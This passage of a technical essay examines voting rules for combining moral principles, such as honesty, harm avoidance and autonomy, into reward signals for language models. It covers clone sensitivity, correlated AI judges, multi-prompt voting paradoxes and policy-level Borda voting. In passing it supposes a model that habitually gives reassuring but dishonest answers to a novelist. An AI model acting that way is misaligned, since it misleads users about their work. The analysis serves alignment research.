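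Copies of D don't affect the result under this rule. In the trolley case, no theory ranks pushing first, so pushing has no weight either. Doing nothing therefore wins, however many ways there are to flick the switch. The Pluri-Borda rule and a measure with equal thirds both make splitting harmless, but they lead to opposite choices for Sophie.

Nehring, who lists moral uncertainty among the possible applications, argues for the rule partly by showing how easily inferior options can distort the ordinary Borda rule. In one example, 99% of voters rank option A first and option B second. The other 1% rank B first and A last, with 100 inferior options in between. B wins under the Borda rule.

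In a set of *G* responses, a principle can rank response A first and response B last, a gap of *G* − 1 places. If all the other principles rank B one place above A, A still finishes ahead of B whenever the first principle's credence exceeds 1/*G*. That threshold is 12.5% for a set of eight and about 1.6% for a set of 64. Larger sets reduce sampling noise, but they also let a principle with very little credence decide the order of two responses if it ranks all the others between them.

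The Pluri-Borda rule has problems of its own. Suppose three principles rank three responses as follows:

| Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | X, Y, Z |
| 0.40 | Y, Z, X |
| 0.09 | Z, Y, X |

Y wins with a weighted margin of 0.064, against 0.010 for X. Without Z, X beats Y by 51 to 49. Voting theorists usually use Tideman's 1987 definition, under which options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. Y and Z meet that definition, so the Pluri-Borda rule fails the usual test of independence from clones. It passes a weaker test that covers only clones that tie head-to-head. Nehring thinks the change of winner is reasonable here, because Y beats Z by far more than X does, which is some evidence in Y's favour.

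The rule can also penalize a response for improving. If the principle with 9% of the credence moves Y from second place to first, Z is no longer any principle's favourite and loses its weight. X then wins, even though Y has only moved up. Nehring argues that the intuition against such results assumes that everything else stays the same, whereas here the weights have changed. That may be an adequate defence for a theory of choice, but the result is awkward for a training signal, because a model could receive a lower reward for improving a response by one principle's standards. The ordinary Borda rule never penalizes such an improvement when the other responses and their relative order stay the same.

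### Choosing a measure for text

The probability that a language model produces each response already provides a measure. Two wordings of an answer share the answer's total probability, so splitting an answer into two wordings is harmless. A developer who samples responses at random and keeps the duplicates is already estimating Borda scores under this measure, since a common answer appears more often. On this view, the second version of D is evidence that the model often gives that answer, so it doesn't need correcting.

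As before, however, the probabilities reflect the model's habits. If the model often reassures people, the bad answers could exceed the 40% share at which A overtakes B.

The developer could instead give every distinct answer the same size, however often the model produces it. The developer would then have to decide which responses count as the same answer. By Tideman's definition, C and D in the original example are clones, because no principle ranks A or B between them. B wins if C and D share one third, but A wins if they count as two answers with a quarter each. The choice between the gentle answer and the plain one therefore depends on whether the developer counts an evasion and a falsehood as the same answer.

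That is partly a moral question. Someone who cares mainly about whether the novelist learns the truth may see little difference between C and D, while someone who thinks lying is much worse than avoiding a question will want to keep them apart. Grouping the responses with software doesn't remove the need for this judgment. Such software often uses an embedding, which represents each text as a point in space and places similar texts close together. "Your book is ready" and "your book is not ready" could end up close together because they share most of their words, even though an honesty model should score them very differently.

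The developer could use the principle reward models to judge similarity, merging two responses if their scores under every principle differ by no more than a single response's scores vary when it is scored repeatedly. Similarity would then depend on the qualities the principles measure, and the scores wouldn't need a common unit. But one response could match a second, and the second a third, even though the first and third clearly differ, so the developer would need a rule for dividing such chains into groups. Two responses could also match on every listed principle but differ in some way the developer forgot to include.

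### Reward learning that resists clones

Ordinary reward models have the same weakness, since they too order responses by something like a Borda score. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. It starts from a definition of robustness to approximate clones. For any tolerance, however small, there must be a distance such that adding a response within that distance of an existing one has two results:

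- The new response and its neighbour receive scores that differ by no more than the tolerance.
- No existing response's score changes by more than the tolerance.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang show that standard Bradley-Terry fitting fails this test. Their method weights each response by how much of the space of responses it represents. A response's weight *w* is the probability that it is the nearest candidate to a point picked at random from that space.

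Suppose the space is a line from 0 to 1, with responses at 0.2 and 0.8. Each has a weight of 0.5. Adding a near-duplicate of the first at 0.21 changes the weights to 0.205, 0.300 and 0.495. The two similar responses have a combined weight of 0.505, close to the first response's original 0.5, and the distant response loses only 0.005.

The method multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, and adds a small penalty for large scores:

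$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

Here *P* is the share of judges who prefer *y* to *y′*, *r* is the fitted score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the proof for ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting, shows that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores with *w* as the measure. The method is therefore a version of the remedy that MacAskill and colleagues propose, with a response's size set by the region around it. If A, B and D represent equally large regions, the fitted model ranks B first with or without a second version of D very close to the first.

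The guarantee covers a bounded space of responses with straight-line distance, and it requires judges' preferences to change gradually as responses change. That requirement can fail for text, since adding the word "not" may barely move a response in the embedding but reverse most judges' opinions. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee also depends on the chosen embedding, distance and space, so the developer has to specify when two responses are close instead of finding duplicates. The weights can also favour strange responses, because a response with no close neighbours represents a large region. If a bad answer to the novelist had a weight above 0.4 for this reason, A would win again.

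Maximal lotteries, which choose responses using only head-to-head results, are also only a partial solution. Exact copies do not affect them, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. For example, if every judge finds a near-copy very slightly better than the original, all of the original's probability moves to the near-copy.

### Splitting one principle into two

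Principles can be duplicated too. Suppose a developer adds a second honesty model that ranks the responses exactly as the first does, gives it a credence of 0.4 as well, and rescales the credences to sum to one. Honesty's share rises from 40% to 57%, and the share for avoiding harm falls from 30% to 21%. That is below the 25% that A needs in the original set of four, so B wins. If the two honesty models share the original 0.4, the result does not change, because

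$$c_1 b(y) + c_2 b(y) = (c_1 + c_2)\,b(y)$$

The Borda rule is therefore easier to protect against duplicated principles than against duplicated responses. Credences already weight principles the way a measure weights responses, and the developer has to set credences anyway. My Favourite Theory lacks this protection, because dividing the leading theory into several versions can leave another theory with the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues count this against My Favourite Theory and see no way to fix it with a measure.

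The danger from overlapping criteria is greatest when developers weight every criterion equally. A long document such as Claude's constitution may treat one topic in many sentences and another in a few. With equal weights, the topic the drafters divided most finely would get the most votes. Fitting the weights to overall rankings, as Gaebler and colleagues did, lets overlapping criteria share influence. A developer who starts from moral credences could set a total weight for each broad principle, then divide it among the criteria under that principle.

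Partial overlap is harder to see. The honesty and autonomy models agree on five of the six pairs of responses to the novelist, and together they make up the 70% majority for B over A. If the autonomy model is mostly detecting honesty, the developer has given honesty far more weight than intended.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about how sentences relate, such as whether one implies or contradicts another. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common answer among the 100 people who had labelled that question.

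Kohli then measured how strongly each pair of judges tended to make errors on the same questions. If the average correlation is φ, a panel of *k* judges provides about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

On the first dataset, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The equivalent numbers for the other two datasets were 2.35 and 2.48. In another test, where judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt, the number was 1.99. At a correlation of 0.391, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

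All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. In the other three tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but a developer would need the correct answers to know which judge was best.

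Using models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.389 between families, compared with about 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving better judges more weight also helped little, and the best stable method of combining votes closed only about 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

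The result applies most directly to a developer who uses several AI judges for one principle. Nine judges of honesty, for example, may provide little more information than two or three. The figure could differ, because Kohli tested classification and choices between two responses rather than moral assessments, and newer models may be less alike.

The formula does not show how many independent principles a developer has. Kohli's judges all answered the same question, and the correlation is between their errors. An honesty model and a harm model answer different questions, so their rankings can be similar without either model making a mistake. But developers may build several principle models by giving one AI judge different instructions. If judges from seven families share many mistakes, one judge probably repeats many of its own under different instructions. For example, a judge may overrate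 long responses whether it is scoring honesty or autonomy. Length would then influence two models that together hold 70% of the vote, although neither principle values it.

### Shared errors and real moral agreement

Statistical methods can correct for judges who make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies judges who answer yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are unknown. Common methods assume that the judges' votes are independent given the correct answer, so they overcount agreement between judges who share errors. The paper instead models how each pair of judges tends to vote together. If those tendencies don't depend on the correct answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations.

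If the tendencies differ, the best rule also has to consider which judges agree. In one theoretical example, every judge says yes half the time whatever the correct answer is, so a single vote gives no information about the answer. But the judges mostly vote together when the correct answer is yes and not when it is no. With enough judges, their level of agreement alone is enough to determine the answer. In tests on relevance, toxicity and summaries, the method improved on standard ones.

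Applying such a method directly to principles would be a mistake, because the method treats every vote as evidence about one hidden answer. Suppose a response deceives a user into making a dangerous choice. It is dishonest, harmful and disrespectful of the user's autonomy, so the models for honesty, harm and autonomy should all rank it low. Discounting their agreement would understate how bad the response is.

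A simple model separates the two sources of agreement. Let each score *r* be the response's true merit under the principle, *t*, plus an error *e*. If the errors are unrelated to the merits, the covariance of two models' scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

$$\text{Cov}(r_1, r_2) = \text{Cov}(t_1, t_2) + \text{Cov}(e_1, e_2)$$

The first term is real agreement between the principles, and the second is shared error. A developer can calculate only their sum from the scores. To separate them, the developer also needs trusted human judgments under each principle, which show where each model is wrong and whether the models are wrong about the same responses.

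If the honesty and autonomy models both overrate long responses, lowering their weights is a crude correction, because it also reduces the influence of honesty and autonomy themselves. Avoiding harm then counts for more on every prompt, including those where length makes no difference. It would be better to correct the preference for length, or to use a different kind of judge for one of the two principles.

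How much real agreement between principles should count depends on what their weights mean. If the weights are credences in rival theories, only one of which is correct, agreement counts in full. Two theories with credences of 40% and 30% that both favour B over A add up to a 70% chance that B is better. If the weights express importance, adding up two principles may count the same reason twice. Someone might think that misleading the novelist is wrong only because it prevents an informed choice about the book. For that person, honesty and autonomy overlap, and their combined weight should take this into account. Someone who thinks deception is wrong even when it affects no choice has grounds for giving honesty additional weight.

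Developers can also test whether two models are near-copies by writing responses that should separate them. C and D are a small example. D makes a false claim but leaves the next step to the user, while C avoids the falsehood but steers the user toward another project. The honesty model ranks C higher and the autonomy model ranks D higher, as expected if they measure different things. If the two models also ranked pairs like this one the same way, the developer would have reason to suspect that 70% of the credence rested on a single judgment.

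## Separate votes on many prompts

Every vote so far has concerned a single prompt, but a language model answers many, and a rule that seems fair on each prompt can leave every principle worse off overall. Suppose avoiding harm, honesty and respect for autonomy have equal credence, and a developer holds a separate vote on each of three prompts. Each prompt has two responses, x and y. On the first prompt, y might be slightly more candid than x and leave slightly more to the user, but include a dangerous instruction. The other two prompts follow the same pattern with a different principle on the losing side. The table shows how far y scores above or below x:

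| Prompt | Avoiding harm | Honesty | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The Borda rule picks y on every prompt, because two of the three principles prefer it. Variance voting within each prompt also picks y, because with only two responses it is also a majority vote, in which a loss of 3 counts the same as a gain of 1. Each principle's total is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, whereas it would have been 0 if x had been picked every time.

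This happens because each principle loses the vote on the prompt where its gap is largest. If gap size were unrelated to which principles won, each principle would win two-thirds of the votes and usually gain more than it lost. A developer could check for this problem by comparing a principle's average gap on the prompts where it wins with its average gap on those where it loses.

### Elections for several offices

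Voting theorists know this problem from elections that fill several offices at once. In *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, Benoît and Kornhauser (2009) describe three voters choosing a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief from two candidates each. Each winner gets two of the three votes, and each voter voted for two of the three winners. But if each voter cares most about the office where their candidate lost, all three voters would prefer the losing candidates to the winners.

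They prove that a different voting rule would not solve the problem. A rule that fills each office using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that office always avoids such results only if one voter decides everything. This holds with three or more offices, or with two if at least one of them has three candidates. It holds even when a voter's preference between two judges never depends on who becomes sheriff. The same applies to prompts, so a developer who replaced the Borda rule with a Condorcet method would still face the problem.

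Separate votes on two prompts with two responses each give a Pareto-optimal result if there are no ties. *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) shows this for majority votes on two yes-or-no proposals with an odd number of voters. Any two majorities share at least one voter, who gets their way on both proposals. Likewise, any two groups of principles that each hold more than half the credence share at least one principle. That principle gets its preferred response on both prompts, so no other pair of responses is better for it.

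### One scale for all prompts

Normalizing each principle once, over all the prompts, gives a different result. A gap of *d* between two responses has a variance of *d*²/4, so each principle has variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25 on the three prompts. These average about 0.92, for a standard deviation of about 0.96. Dividing every score by this number preserves the difference between a gap of 3 and a gap of 1. On each prompt, y trails x by (3 − 1 − 1)/(3 × 0.96), or about 0.35, so x wins all three votes.

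The same protection applies to any set of positive weights that stays fixed across prompts. If *w* is the weight on principle *i* and *y* is the response picked on prompt *p*, then

$$\sum_p \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y_p) = \sum_i w_i \sum_p r_i(y_p)$$

Picking the response with the best weighted sum on each prompt therefore also maximizes the weighted sum of the principles' totals. No other set of responses could give every principle a higher total, because that set would then have a higher weighted sum. GDPO's second normalization, across the training batch, doesn't provide this guarantee, because the first normalization has already made all the gaps equal on prompts with two responses.

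Using a single scale for a principle requires its scores to be comparable across prompts, so that a loss of 3 on the first prompt really outweighs gains of 1 on the other two. It doesn't require a unit of honesty to equal a unit of harm. A developer could check whether a reward model's score gaps track moral importance across prompts by asking judges, for example, whether the deception in a response to one prompt is worse than the exaggeration in a response to another.

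If a principle's scores are not comparable across prompts, we can't justify the single scale, but we also can't add 1 + 1 − 3 to show that the principle lost out. A weaker form of the complaint could still hold, because Benoît and Kornhauser need only a ranking of whole sets of outcomes, not numbers that can be added. For example, an honesty theory might rank three slightly imperfect answers above two perfect answers and a serious lie without giving any of them a score.

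### Gustafsson's sequential objection

Gustafsson shows that a person can face a similar problem with only two theories if their credences change. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) had argued in *In defence of my favourite theory* that following the theory with the highest credence gives consistent choices over time. Gustafsson's later paper argues against that rule, the Borda rule and variance voting.

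Suppose someone is equally confident in two theories and is about to read a strong new argument for one of them, without knowing which. The argument will raise their credence in the theory it supports to 60%. They will then face one of two choices, depending on what the argument says:

| Theory the argument supports | One-sided option | Moderate option |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 5 on theory 1, 1 on theory 2 | 4 on both |
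| Theory 2 | 1 on theory 1, 5 on theory 2 | 4 on both |

With two options and two theories, the Borda rule follows the theory with more credence, as does variance voting over the available options. Both therefore select the one-sided option in both situations.

Before the person reads the argument, there is a 60% chance that it will support theory 1 if theory 1 is correct, since Bayes' rule gives 0.6 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.6. The plan's expected value on theory 1 is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and by symmetry it is also 3.4 on theory 2. Always taking the moderate option would give 4 on either theory. The person can therefore be certain that they are following the worse plan, even though they don't know which theory is correct and have never compared the theories' units. With these values, the problem arises whenever the argument raises the credence by less than 25 percentage points.

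Gustafsson also lets a separate coin toss determine which choice the person faces, because it may seem contrived for the new argument to determine it. Depending on the toss, one option is worth either 7 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, or the reverse. The alternative is always worth 6 on both. With the same shift in credence, following the voting rules has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, while always taking the alternative gives 6.

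### Replies to the objection

The person could adopt a plan before reading the argument and stick to it. At that point, each theory would recommend the one-sided option only in the situation where it gets 5, so neither would recommend it in both. Gustafsson replies that sticking to the plan would mean ignoring new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the starting moment special.

Another reply is to include more options when computing ranks or variances. If there are infinitely many possible options, most Borda scores are undefined. The variance is also undefined for theories such as total utilitarianism, which set no upper limit on value. A measure, which assigns sizes to sets of options, can make these quantities finite, but Gustafsson thinks the choice of sizes is hard to justify. MacAskill and colleagues suggest basing the measure on a person's original credences over possible options,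 but it seems odd that the right choice now should depend on those credences.

Including only the plans available at the start would avoid both infinities and the worse result. But the choice in one situation would then depend on what the person could have done in the other, which they can no longer reach. Gustafsson finds this implausible.

One might also question using a 60% chance to evaluate the plan, since the person considers the two outcomes equally likely before reading. Using 50% would only lower the plan's value to 3. Gustafsson also rejects this way of calculating, because in other cases it would count against maximizing expected value even when the theories have a common unit.

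Fixed exchange rates between theories avoid the problem, even if the rates are arbitrary. Suppose one unit on theory 2 counts for only a tenth of a unit on theory 1. The person then takes the one-sided option only when the argument supports theory 1. This plan is worth 4.6 on theory 1 and only 2.8 on theory 2, but no other plan is better on both. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value with arbitrary rates might still be the best approach, as long as the rates never change. The paper also leaves open whether rationality requires being certain of a single moral theory.

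### From one person's choices to a model's training

A developer who sets the credences once and trains on independent prompts would not face Gustafsson's two-theory cases. The principle with more credence would win every vote between two responses, so it could not end up worse off. The three-prompt example still applies to such a developer because it adds a third principle, which lets a different majority form on each prompt. The example doesn't require learning, and the developer could hold the three votes in any order or all at once.

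The reply about planning ahead is stronger for a developer than for Gustafsson's decision-maker. The developer chooses how the model will behave before users send their prompts, so the start is a special moment. The other prompts are not lost opportunities either, because the model will answer them too. It seems reasonable for the choice on one prompt to take account of the others.

However, the totals may combine effects on different people. Suppose y endangers one user and makes two others slightly safer. If a principle of avoiding harm adds up harms, these effects can be weighed against each other. A principle based on duties to each user might not allow this, so a total of −1 would misrepresent that principle.

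Gustafsson's problem returns if the developer lets the credences vary from prompt to prompt, much as Szabo and Modgil let them vary from action to action. Suppose the developer gives theory 1 a credence of 60% on one prompt and 40% on another, with the same options as in Gustafsson's first case. The Borda rule would choose the one-sided option both times, for a total score of 6 on each theory. Choosing the moderate option both times would have given 8 on each. The Borda rule's choice is a clear mistake if the scores are accurate, but it may not be one if the developer lowered a credence because that theory's scores were unreliable on that prompt.

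### Voting in a sequence of actions

Ecoffet and Lehman brought moral voting to reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many small actions and the value of each depends on what follows. For each theory they estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total choiceworthiness the theory assigns to the future if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy the theories have jointly produced. Their version of variance voting gives each theory one scale for all states:

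$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\text{average over states of } v_i(s)}$$

Here *v* is the variance of theory *i*'s *Q* values across the actions available in one state, and the average covers the states the agent encounters. The agent divides each theory's *Q* values by that theory's σ, multiplies them by the agent's credence in that theory, and takes the action with the largest sum. While the σ values stay constant, this is the same as training on a fixed weighted sum of the theories' rewards.

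Their other method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At each step, a separate neural network for each theory uses some of that theory's budget to vote for or against every action. The agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted vote total. The networks are trained in competition with each other, each to maximize its own theory's value. In principle, this lets a network save votes for the decisions that most affect that value.

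The two methods are closely related. Suppose each vote uses up its square from a theory's budget, and the theory must vote with its true *Q* values, though it may change their zero point in each state and their overall scale. If the sequence of states is fixed, using the whole budget gives the variance-voting formula.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on trolley problems in small grid worlds. In the simplest, a trolley will hit between one and ten people unless the agent diverts it toward one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm the agent causes. A second problem adds the option of pushing a large man onto the tracks and puts two people on the side track, so diverting the trolley becomes a compromise. A third adds a "doomsday" action that both theories rank last.

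| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| More people on the main track | No effect in a single dilemma | The agent diverts the trolley more readily |
| A compromise between the theories' favourites | Almost never chosen | Chosen when credences are similar |
| A doomsday option that neither theory favours | No effect | Can change the choice |

Nash voting ignored the number of people because each theory had only one decision to spend its budget on. When each episode contained two dilemmas, with the second unknown in advance, theories sometimes saved votes for higher stakes. But training was often unstable, and Nash voting on two successive compromise problems never converged. The experiments used one training run per variant, so they illustrate the methods' behavior more than they measure its reliability.

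A fourth problem shows how separate votes can go wrong within a single sequence. To push the large man, the agent must first lie to a guard. Standard *Q*-learning computes each theory's values as if that theory will control the next action, so utilitarianism votes strongly for the lie because a push would follow. Deontology then often wins the vote on pushing. The agent ends up lying without pushing the man, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by estimating each theory's values from the actions the agent would actually take.

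Bargaining is another way to allow trades across decisions. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) models a morally uncertain person as a set of parts that are committed to different theories and bargain with one another. If parts committed to the three principles in the earlier example bargained over all three prompts together, each could give up two gains of 1 to avoid a loss of 3, which would be impossible if they bargained over each prompt separately.

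### Which dilemmas set the scale

A scale shared across states depends on which states the developer includes. In a simplified trolley problem with one decision, diverting the trolley is better by *X* − 1 lives under utilitarianism and worse by 1 unit under deontology. If *X* is spread evenly between 1 and 10, utilitarianism's typical gap between the two options (the square root of the average squared gap) is about 5.2. Deontology's is 1. At equal credences, variance voting with one scale per theory diverts the trolley only if *X* is above about 6.2. If *X* is instead spread evenly between 1 and 4, utilitarianism's typical gap falls to about 1.7, and the threshold falls to about 2.7.

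An agent that could divert a trolley to save four people, killing one, would therefore do nothing in the first case and divert it in the second. The two cases differ only in which other dilemmas are in the pool. Similarly, adding many prompts about weapons to a training set could increase the spread of the harm scores and so reduce the harm model's influence on every other prompt. Within any fixed pool, the single scale still prevents a result that is worse for every principle.

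The agent's own choices can also affect the pool. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which two equally credible theories disagree about an action. Taking the action leads to states where theory 1's variance is 1,252 and theory 2's is 1,300. Theory 1's lower variance strengthens its vote and reverses the choice. The opposite action then strengthens theory 2's vote and reverses the choice again, so the agent switches back and forth forever. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that choosing each action half the time would be stable.

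With single prompts, the developer chooses the pool, but the responses sampled for each prompt still change as the model learns. An AI agent working over many steps affects which situations it encounters, so it could end up in a cycle like this.

### Ranking whole policies by volume

Another approach keeps the Borda rule but applies it to complete policies. The three-prompt example has eight policies, one for each way of choosing x or y on every prompt. Suppose each principle ranks the policies by the total score it assigns them. Always choosing x then ranks above four of the other seven policies under every principle, while always choosing y ranks above only three.

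| Prompts answered with y | Borda total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3.00 |

The Borda rule now selects x throughout. Its earlier error came from voting separately on each prompt, not from using ranks. Ranking policies still requires comparing results across prompts under each principle, but the rule needs only the resulting order.

The number of policies doubles with every additional two-response prompt, so listing them soon becomes impossible. Alamdari and colleagues replace counting with volume. They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, which makes the set of all policies a solid shape with flat sides. A policy's score for one person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that the person likes less. The Borda rule then selects the policy π with the largest total:

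$$\max_\pi \sum_i F_i\big(J_i(\pi)\big)$$

Here *J* is person *i*'s expected reward from the policy, and *F* is the share of the volume with a lower reward. To pool principles, a developer could multiply each principle's term by the credence in that principle. If policies can randomize between x and y in the three-prompt example, always choosing x beats two-thirds of the volume under every principle, and always choosing y beats one-third. Always choosing x again has the highest total.

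Finding the best policy is hard because *F* is S-shaped, and a sum of S-shaped curves can have several peaks. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that no efficient algorithm solves the general problem, but they leave the question open. If the best policy lies on the upper, flattening part of every person's curve, standard convex optimization can find it approximately. Otherwise, they divide each curve into steps and use integer programming, with a yes-or-no variable for each step and person.

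The Borda rule is also related to a fairness rule that maximizes the lowest share any person gets. There is always a policy that every person ranks above at least 1/*e* (about 37%) of the possible policies, measured by volume. Any such policy also achieves at least 1/*e* of the highest possible Borda total.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, which gives 243 possible states. The people affected care about different warehouses and report their losses on different scales. The researchers sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate the curves and averaged the results over ten versions of each scenario.

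With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the Borda rule produced nearly equal outcomes. Its Gini index was 0.02, where 0 is perfect equality, compared with 0.44 for maximizing the sum of raw rewards. The raw sum gave one person almost no weight because the rewards differed in scale. With ten people who cared about random subsets of the warehouses, the index was 0.10 for the Borda rule and 0.20 for the raw sum. The fairness rule was slightly more equal than the Borda rule in the first scenario and clearly more equal in the second.

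### Applying these methods to language models

Alamdari and colleagues say their methods need further advances to handle more than thousands of people, states and actions. A language model has far more states, because every possible partial response is a state. Almost all of its possible policies would also produce gibberish, so measuring volume over all of them would raise the same difficulty as the broad version of the Borda rule.

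Restricting the vote to sensible responses would not fully solve this. Over many independent prompts, the total scores of random policies are approximately normally distributed, and any good policy scores far above their average. Raising one principle from 3 to 4 standard deviations above average adds about 0.13 percentage points of volume, while raising another from 4 to 10 adds only 0.003. The second principle would need about 40 times the credence of the first for the two gains to count equally. The rule would therefore mostly favor whichever principle was doing worst, and the credences would have little effect.

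No published work appears to apply Nash voting or Borda voting by volume to language models. Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed scales in translation that are close to Ecoffet and Lehman's form of variance voting, but their rewards were not moral principles.

Liang and colleagues also combine policies, but they mix versions of a model trained on different rewards instead of voting. One version represents failure on any reward, and the developer can change the weights without retraining. In the ideal form of the method, the sizes of the rewards affect the result, so a loss of 3 counts for more than a gain of 1. In practice, the training standardizes each reward within each prompt, which makes those gaps equal when there are two responses. With equal weights, the method should therefore still favour y on all three prompts.

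Holding the vote among finished models is more practical. A developer could train 20 versions with different settings, have each answer the same 10,000 prompts, and rank the versions by their average score under each principle. The Borda rule would then choose one version, but never one that another version beat under every principle. Large losses on a few prompts would lower a version's average. The winner could still depend on which 20 versions the developer trained.
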